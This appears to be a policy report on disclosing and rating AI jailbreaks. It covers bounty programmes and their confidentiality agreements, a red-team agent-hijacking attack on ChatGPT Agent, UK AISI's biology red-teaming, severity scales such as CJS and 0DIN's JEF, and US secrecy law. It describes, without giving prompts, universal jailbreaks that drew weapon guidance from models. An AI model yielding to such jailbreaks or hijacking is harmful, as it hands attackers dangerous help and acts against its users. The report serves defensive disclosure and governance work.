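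Later proposals dealt more with how disclosure would work in practice. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. They want researchers to use a standard flaw report that names the system, gives times, explains how to reproduce the flaw and identifies the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers appear.

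Their second proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Researchers need one because a developer's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a company could read either ban broadly enough to cover red teaming. They propose that the company publish rules for testers and take no legal action without evidence that a tester broke them.

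Longpre and Appel also propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would receive flaw reports and pass them to the affected developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre rather than the developer would set the length of the embargo and decide whether to extend it. The centre would need strong security because it would accumulate a large collection of working jailbreaks.

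In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, advice for developers on programmes that let the public report ways around a model's safeguards. Professional Security notes that the advice drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan. *From bugs to bypasses* recommends that developers define clearly what counts as a success, look for weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

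The British bodies warned that sorting reports can take a lot of staff time and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They left several questions open, including how public a programme should be and how companies should handle an attack that works on each other's models. Longpre and Appel would give the second question to their coordination centre. The British bodies asked for more research.

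FLARE-AI, from 2026, is the most fully built proposal. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only 3 let reporters stay anonymous, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one run by MITRE, an American non-profit. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

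They then built an open-source form. It first asks a few questions about the kind of flaw, then shows only the questions that apply, so a reporter sees 17 to 30 fields, 6 of them compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers and coordinators at once. The report is machine-readable, so a recipient can load it into its own system.

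Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Red teamers and security researchers tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so some questions appear only when they apply. Child-safety experts warned that possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who attaches such images to a report as evidence might break the law by sending it. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

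Those sessions could show whether people find the form usable, but not whether developers fix flaws sooner. The researchers released the tool in July 2026 with a way to send reports directly to CERT/CC, but its effect still depends on whether developers act on the reports they receive.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Most AI companies fall far short of these proposals. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

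The largest developers have channels, but what a finder may report and say afterwards depends heavily on the channel. Four of them show the range:

| Channel | What it is for | Who can use it | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty (March 2026 terms) | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
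| OpenAI's biology bounty (July 2026 terms) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000 | Only what the agreement allows |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks in that model | Anyone, with no confidentiality agreement | None | Findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed the timing |
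| Anthropic's public bug bounty (May 2026 terms) | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Anyone who follows the rules | Yes, for eligible flaws | Findings, once Anthropic confirms in writing |

Anthropic gives accepted participants in its biology bounty free access to a copy of its latest safeguarded model and a set of harmful biology questions. They try to find one jailbreak that gets detailed answers across the set. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may tell the public that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose the jailbreaks, the questions, details of the classifiers, which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide what counts as substantial harmful information, and it may use and publish what participants submit.

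OpenAI's programme works similarly. For its GPT-5.5 round in the spring, participants had to find a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions without triggering moderation. Under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the round into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws.

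Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays researchers nothing but leaves them free to report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic launched the programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, around the time it restored access to the model after the US government's export order of June 2026.

A jailbreak that fits none of these programmes usually goes to an email address. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounty and asks for them by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes the same request but gives a different address. Longpre and colleagues complained about this sort of duplication.

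The same two documents contain Anthropic's safe harbour. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, and to acknowledge a report within three business days. But Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, whereas Longpre and Appel would have the company take no action unless it had evidence that a tester broke the rules. Anthropic also doesn't explicitly promise to keep the researcher's account open. Its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so a person who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that the safe harbour applies. Anthropic may never have sued anyone over such a report, but a cautious university lawyer would still want a written promise that it won't.

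Other companies offer fewer ways to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google directs people to tools inside its products. When the two tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but had nowhere to describe the method behind a universal jailbreak. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

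### The argument over confidentiality agreements

Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Both know the disclosure channels first-hand, but they would also benefit from the changes they propose, since researchers in their field want credit and publications.

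Critics of the confidentiality agreements in AI biology bounties accept that the agreements address a serious risk, because a jailbreak that gets out before the developer has fixed it could help someone build a weapon. They object to how much the agreements cover and how long they last. Under the older practice for disclosing software flaws, a finder kept quiet for a few months and could still warn other affected parties privately. The biology bounty agreements have no end date, and a participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to tell the competitor.

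Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies and promises never to restrict this. In its biology bounty, however, participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. A careful participant would assume that the stricter rule applies and ask before disclosing.

Critics also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves and have reason to understate it. If the rubric is unpublished, the finder can't contest the rating. The critics suspect that some companies leave reports unanswered because a written record could help somebody sue them later. Legal scholars have described that incentive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company acted on it. Outsiders couldn't distinguish such a company from one whose staff were too busy to reply.

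Developers have said little about their reasons. Anthropic says that its agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. This is understandable because if the test questions leaked, applicants could prepare for them and others would learn which biological details worry the company. A small change to a resolved jailbreak may also make it work again. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for a problem that takes long-term work, but that seems a poor reason not to have a place to send urgent reports.

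Confidentiality terms can also loosen once a programme is established. In May 2026 Anthropic let the partners in Glasswing, a programme in which companies use its models to look for software flaws, share their findings with other security teams and the public. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for the restrictions. Software flaws like these are easier to share safely than a jailbreak that elicits weapons advice.

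Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics, allow appeals to an independent expert and run their programmes all year, as both biology bounties now do. In the longer term, they want an outside clearing house, similar to Longpre and Appel's coordination centre but also responsible for grading reports. It would notify every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take.

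The narrower agreement looks better than the biology bounties' current terms. The developers' plausible reasons justify protecting the prompts, the test questions and the details of the classifiers. They don't explain why a researcher should need consent to say, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic will publish other companies' unfixed software flaws after 30 or 45 days, so it evidently accepts that the party responsible for a flaw shouldn't have the final say on when the public hears about it. Software flaws are different in that a patch is easier to verify and users can act on the news, but that difference bears on how much detail to publish.

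If official channels are too restrictive, capable people may avoid them. One commenter on an online forum said that OpenAI's biology bounty fit their interests well, but that signing the agreement was a lot to ask. Some people post the jailbreaks they find on social media instead, and Anthropic has warned that others might sell theirs if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

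In July 2025, CAISI reported a serious problem in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and browse websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI's team had early access to the product, which helped them understand how it was built, and they later attacked the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that takes control of an AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI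 reported the attack immediately. OpenAI published its account that September, well after the fix, and described what the attack achieved without giving the steps.

Almost everything about the case favoured a quick result. CAISI already worked with OpenAI and knew whom to contact. OpenAI ran the product on its own servers and could change it for everyone. Part of the attack relied on traditional software flaws, and fixing those would be enough to stop the whole attack. Nobody had to apply to a programme or argue about a reward. The attack worked "approximately" half the time, so it might pass or fail OpenAI's later test for its public bounty depending on the day, which shows how arbitrary a threshold can be.

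UK AISI's work with OpenAI is closer to what most jailbreak reports require. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers, and the institute then attacked again.

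OpenAI never completely fixed the flaw. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it had inside information that attackers lack, and OpenAI's system for banning accounts was switched off for it. The jailbreaks took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Making an attack difficult and likely to attract attention is a reasonable standard for a jailbreak fix, though it is much harder to write into an embargo than "patched".

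### What the three researchers could do

The researchers should not sign anything at first, because a confidentiality agreement could restrict whom they may warn. They should therefore list the people who ought to know about the jailbreak before considering any bounty. The biology bounties don't cover a cyber jailbreak in any case. If the model is Fable 5, Anthropic's HackerOne programme would accept the report without a confidentiality agreement.

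Red teams should also stop collecting harmful output once they have shown that a jailbreak works. Anthropic asks people who test its infrastructure to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove that it exists, and this is a sensible rule for jailbreaks too. The team may need a few more requests to estimate how often the jailbreak works, but these can be harmless or borderline.

The researchers have two findings, a jailbreak and a software flaw, and should report them separately. The model's developer needs the jailbreak, the model version, how the researchers accessed it, and a line such as "worked on 31 of 40 attempts between 3 and 5 November". A short transcript excerpt is probably enough evidence, with the rest available through a secure channel. The maintainers of the other program need the flaw that the attack code exploits, but not the jailbreak, and the ordinary 90-day disclosure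 process suits them well. The researchers must first confirm the flaw on their own isolated copy of the program, because maintainers already have enough reports from AI tools and many disclosure programmes reject ones that nobody has checked.

Deciding how to notify other AI developers is harder. Testing the jailbreak on their models might breach their terms, but without testing it the researchers can't say whether it works. They could tell each company that they have a method that defeated a competitor's cyber safeguards, and send the jailbreak's wording only to companies that reply with a named contact and a secure way to receive it. They could also go through CERT/CC instead, perhaps using FLARE-AI, and let people with more experience contact the companies.

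The first message to the developer should include a publication date. Ninety days' notice is conventional and easy to defend, and Anthropic asks people who report flaws to mention any plans to publish. The researchers should present the date as a plan and leave out any request for money, because Anthropic withdraws its safe harbour from anyone who appears to be making threats. If they hear nothing for 15 days, they can take the report to an outside coordinator, as Anthropic will do when a software maintainer ignores it.

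If a software developer hasn't answered after 90 days, Project Zero would publish the technical details. AI researchers who publish their jailbreak prompts in the same situation give attackers a working tool against people who can't defend themselves, and the developer might still not respond. The researchers could reasonably disclose that the jailbreak exists, which model it affects and how often it works, while withholding the prompts. Even then, they could lose whatever protection they had, because Anthropic's terms require researchers to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone that a flaw exists, and set no deadline for that confirmation.

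## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

When the three researchers send in their report, the developer will probably have other reports waiting. It has to decide whether to call engineers in at the weekend or leave the fix until the next release. The researchers have to decide how long to stay silent, and somebody has to decide whether to tell a government. These decisions all depend on how serious the jailbreak is. People who don't share a scale can disagree about the rating without knowing whether they disagree about the facts. The US government and Anthropic had such a dispute in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The jailbreak's severity was still contested two weeks after the government imposed export controls on the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

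### The scale for software

Software security has had a common scale for almost two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the Base metrics describe whatever stays constant about a flaw, the Threat metrics describe what changes over time, and the Environmental metrics describe a particular user's systems. If nobody fills in the last two groups, the calculation assumes the worst for both. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, up to 6.9 as Medium, up to 8.9 as High, and from 9.0 as Critical. Many organisations tie their repair deadlines to these bands, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*

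This use of CVSS has a poor record. A CVSS score mostly measures how bad a flaw could be, and organisations rarely add information about whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances. A scale for jailbreaks may therefore be useful as a common language but still be a bad way to set deadlines automatically.

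### Anthropic's draft of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). To find the level, the assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points.

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
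|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It offers nothing new (0) | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (0) | It works on many different targets or tasks |
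| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in breaking into computers, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model produces 50 pieces of attack code and only 2 work, an attacker needs expertise to find those 2, which lowers the gain.

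Anthropic means the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. Adding points suits such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another for breadth and one point higher for discoverability would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous.

Because the draft adds up points for separate factors, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still earn points for working on many tasks, even though it adds little risk. The draft therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

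For any other finding, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two of the draft's worked examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

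### Log4Shell, then and now

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a piece of logging software that a great many other programs use. It became public in December 2021 and received a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, the jailbreak would be severe if no other tool or model could find the flaw, because the attacker would gain something very valuable. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to do essentially the same thing would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

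The flaw's CVSS Base score doesn't fall in this way, because the Base metrics don't account for time. The two scores don't conflict, because the scales rate different things. An administrator who still has an unpatched server should act on the 10.0, while the developer of the jailbroken model can reasonably act on the zero.

### Scoring the three researchers' jailbreak

The three researchers could score much of their finding themselves. The jailbreak is broad, since it works on most of the cyber requests they tried, and if it succeeds 31 times in 40, a user won't need many retries. Capability gain is harder to score, because they have a piece of attack code and don't know how unusual it is. They could run an ordinary scanner and a widely available model over the vulnerable program and see whether either finds the same flaw. They would probably learn more about severity from this than from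 another hundred jailbroken answers.

Scoring discoverability gives researchers an odd incentive to publish. If trusted reporters keep a method to themselves, its discoverability score is zero, which could lower the overall severity level and make the fix less urgent. Publishing the method raises the score. This is a reasonable way to describe the risk today, since attackers can't use a technique they can't get. But keeping a method secret doesn't stop others from finding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. When jailbreaks are that plentiful, somebody else may soon find a similar one.

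The draft also seems to contradict itself. An easy-to-find technique known only to a trusted reporter qualifies for the top score, because it is effectively public, and also for zero, because the reporter is keeping it confidential. It would be better to score how hard the technique is to find, regardless of who currently knows it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. The framework is still a draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

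The assessor rates each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope determine severity, meaning how much damage the jailbreak could do. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine likelihood. The assessor adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain has the most influence because it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Presumably, a jailbreak with a large gain can't get a trivial rating just because it is hard to find, and one with a small gain can't get a high rating just because it is widely known. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. People already sell this service on the black market, so a jailbreak that offers nothing more has zero capability gain. The rating could be higher if the jailbroken model ran a better attack than the ones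 for sale.

The Forum still wants developers to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using their ordinary policies and the usual security ratings.

The framework is so similar to the July draft that Tom's Hardware wonders whether Anthropic, one of the Forum's founders, had a hand in it, though the outlet has no confirmation. Both measure gain against whatever attackers can already get. They differ in some details that could change a rating:

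- Capability gain: Anthropic's top score is for output at expert level or a large speed-up for experts. The Forum's is for a jailbroken model that performs about as well as the same model without safeguards.
- Breadth: in the Forum's version a jailbreak gets the maximum if it works, without redesign, in two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. A jailbreak that works in ten categories gets no more.
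- Discovery: the Forum's zero is for techniques that take a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure to find. This comes closer to measuring the difficulty itself.
- Small gains: Anthropic adds the points, so a small gain from an easy, public and broad technique could reach the same level as a large gain from an obscure one. The Forum's ceiling should hold the small gain down.

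The Forum's treatment of small gains seems better for deciding what to fix first. A developer with only one free team would want that team to work on the obscure jailbreak that gives attackers something new, unless the public jailbreak is already doing damage.

### A score for how widely a jailbreak works

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates something else. 0DIN pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, and it wanted a way to rank techniques by how many models and subjects they work on and how good the forbidden answers are. Its score runs from 0 to 10:

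JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique defeats, and BM is the share of tested models it defeats. RT, retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works, and is zero if nobody can adapt the technique to a different subject. FD, fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1.

In 0DIN's own example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95. Vendors count for more than models because companies build their safeguards separately, so a technique that defeats several companies' safeguards probably exploits something they share. 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model other than those from xAI and Mistral and Cohere's Command R, because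 it found that those models too readily produce output their own rules prohibit.

The formula has no term for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities. One of 0DIN's five standard tests measures how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book a model will reproduce word for word. This test shows whether the safeguard failed, but little about what an attacker would gain, because the book is already easy to get.

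The scales can therefore rank the same two findings in opposite orders. Suppose the three researchers' jailbreak works on one vendor of five and one model of ten, and can't be adapted to anything but cyberattacks. None of 0DIN's five tests covers cyberattacks, but suppose the jailbreak's answers scored 90% on a comparable test. Its total score would be 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.27) = 3.35. Now suppose an old trick works on all five vendors, all ten models and every subject, also at 90%, but its cyberattack answers contain only what is in public tutorials. Its total score would be 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.27) = 9.7. On Anthropic's scale, the old trick would be CJS-0, while the researchers' jailbreak could be High or Critical if its attack code is as good as they fear.

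Both numbers are useful for disclosure. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) presents the 0DIN score as a standard basis for triage and disclosure, and the score does indicate how many companies need a warning. The breadth criterion in the July draft counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on five companies' models. But a developer that used the 0DIN score to decide when to alert staff at night would alert them about the old trick.

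CNAS proposes another set of criteria, for the US government: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth resemble Anthropic's. Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. UK AISI's testing of Fable 5 shows why that could matter. The institute had a jailbreak for single answers within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days, so a rating of the first version would soon have been out of date.

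CNAS proposes matching the government's response to the rating. From mildest to most severe, the responses are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which is sensible when a jailbreak is already circulating.

### Objections to the scales

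Many people will find the moving baseline hardest to accept. As models improve, a jailbreak that would have been Critical one year can be Informational two years later, even though the attack it enables does just as much damage to the victim. The rating changes because it measures what a fix would prevent. For example, stopping one model from finding Log4Shell protects almost nobody if every scanner finds it.

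That reply works for one developer at a time but is weaker for the industry as a whole. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, every other company's jailbreaks may lose points, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each developer could then truthfully say that fixing its own model would achieve little. The Forum's instruction not to ignore a zero helps somewhat. Every rating should also carry a date and name the tools the assessor compared the jailbreak with, so that others can check or redo it later. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and those meetings could supply a common baseline.

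The same baseline influences what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to refuse to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, but not to refuse all such work, because defenders need it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise tells firms to weigh the benefits to defenders. In July, a trick for getting Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code might have received a severity rating, but by September Fable 5.1 let all its users do this, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

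A second objection is that developers are grading their own products. Anthropic had a stake in the choice of criteria. In June it was arguing that weaker models could reproduce what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, and that argument lowers the rating on a scale that gives capability gain the most influence. This doesn't make the criterion wrong, but it does mean that developers have the clearest interest in that score. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help much, because a developer that wants a low rating can decide at the start that the gain was zero, and then nobody scores the other criteria.

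Outsiders may learn little from a severity rating. In the system card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for the model. This may well be accurate, but it would also be accurate if Anthropic knew of several jailbreaks one severity level down.

Published criteria are still an improvement on the private rubrics of the biology bounties, because someone who finds a jailbreak can now score it and dispute a particular number. Somebody independent should settle those disputes. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess it themselves. Resilient Cyber would rather move the scale to an outside standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system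 for flaws in AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the argument for outside ownership is good whichever organization takes over the scale. Government testers have better access to models, while a standards group would be less exposed to a change of administration.

Scoring findings one at a time can also miss an attack built from several minor findings, like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. Under the July draft, an assessor may raise a level when findings combine into something worse. But the assessor has to know about the other findings, which may have been sent to another company or not yet read. It is also unclear whether the exception applies to a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. The safest practice would be to keep findings scored zero on file and review them when a related report comes in.

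The consequences of a jailbreak also depend on what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. A jailbreak that might only embarrass the company in the first case could be disastrous in the second. The developer can't score this for every customer, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own systems. CVSS's Environmental metrics allowed the same kind of adjustment, but most organisations never made it.

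The CJS draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses biological and chemical risk with separate thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. But these thresholds describe what a model can do, so they don't distinguish a biology jailbreak of that model that yields one vague paragraph from one that yields a complete set of instructions.

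0DIN does score answers about chemical and biological weapons, by checking how much of the expected technical content they contain. This measures detail, and a detailed answer may still contain nothing that isn't in a library book. Capability gain would be a better measure in biology too, but it is harder to establish. A tester can run attack code on an isolated machine in a few minutes, but nobody can test a weapon recipe safely or quickly. Publishing the criteria would also be riskier, because they would show which details matter most. A biology scale might therefore need public levels and a partly secret rubric, in which case finders would need an independent assessor even more than they do for cyberattacks.

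## Legal means of controlling a finding

If a government thinks the three researchers' jailbreak is serious, it may want them to keep quiet about it. An official's request would not bind them, and they could publish the next day. To compel them, the government needs either a law that covers the finding or an agreement the researchers have signed. Governments may also want to hear about flaws early, and China and the European Union now require some companies to report them to the authorities.

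| Instrument | Legal source | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Executive Order 13526 | Officials, contractors and others who accept access to US government secrets |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Anyone who has the information |
| Export controls | Export Administration Regulations | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with certain foreigners |
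| Contracts and clearances | The agreement itself | Whoever signed it |
| Duties to report flaws | China's provisions of 2021, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly companies that make or run products |

### Classification

President Obama set the present US classification rules in Executive Order 13526, which federal regulations still cited in August 2026. Only an official with classification authority can classify information, and the government must own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. The information must also belong to one of the order's categories, which include scientific matters related to national security, and the official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

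The ownership condition protects independent researchers, because the government doesn't own a jailbreak they found with their own accounts, however dangerous it is. A red team working under a government contract lacks this protection because it produces its findings for the government. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that no single item does, so a list of 200 test questions could be classified even if none of the questions is classified on its own.

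The case is harder when the researchers send their jailbreak to CAISI. Government testers might try it on an unreleased model and write a memo about the result, and officials could classify that memo. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so the researchers' own report probably doesn't become classifiable just because an official has a copy. But if an official tells them what the memo contains, they may no longer be free to repeat it. The Espionage Act can apply to people without a clearance who pass on defence information. The researchers would be wise to keep a dated record of what they knew before they spoke to anyone in government.

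### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act applies to information regardless of who owns it. It defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

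The Energy Department's rules apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the department's classification director decides. If someone produced the information privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though without details. Secrecy News (2001) dates this requirement to 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the idea of secret private information.

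These rules are hard to reconcile. If private information is secret from the moment it is created, it isn't clear what the Secretary's signature adds. If it becomes secret only when the Secretary signs, someone who publishes before then has arguably disclosed nothing secret.

The Department of Energy used this power in 2001 to classify parts of SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium (*Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, 2001). The owners didn't contest the decision. Secrecy News later called the case unique, then corrected itself because the department's classification director knew of at least one other.

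The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass Restricted Data to anyone in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, with a maximum penalty of life in prison. A person who only has reason to believe that the data will be used in that way faces up to ten years. The law applies whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully.

### *United States v. Progressive*

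In 1979 the government tried to use the Act against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and studied public material to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive* planned to publish his article, and an editor sent the Energy Department a copy to check for technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

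In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction that barred a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries had it or could get it. The government replied that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together. Warren concluded that some of the concepts were not public and that the article was more complete and accurate than anything in print. He thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, but didn't think it would let someone build one in a basement.

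Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but that a later court could correct this mistake. Wrongly allowing publication, he thought, might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The comparison is powerful, but it leaves out how much the article changed the chance of war. Almost any restriction looks minor beside the end of civilisation if the judge doesn't have to estimate that change. Warren had evidence that the article would help, including an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, but "could help a country move faster" could mean saving anything from a week to ten years.

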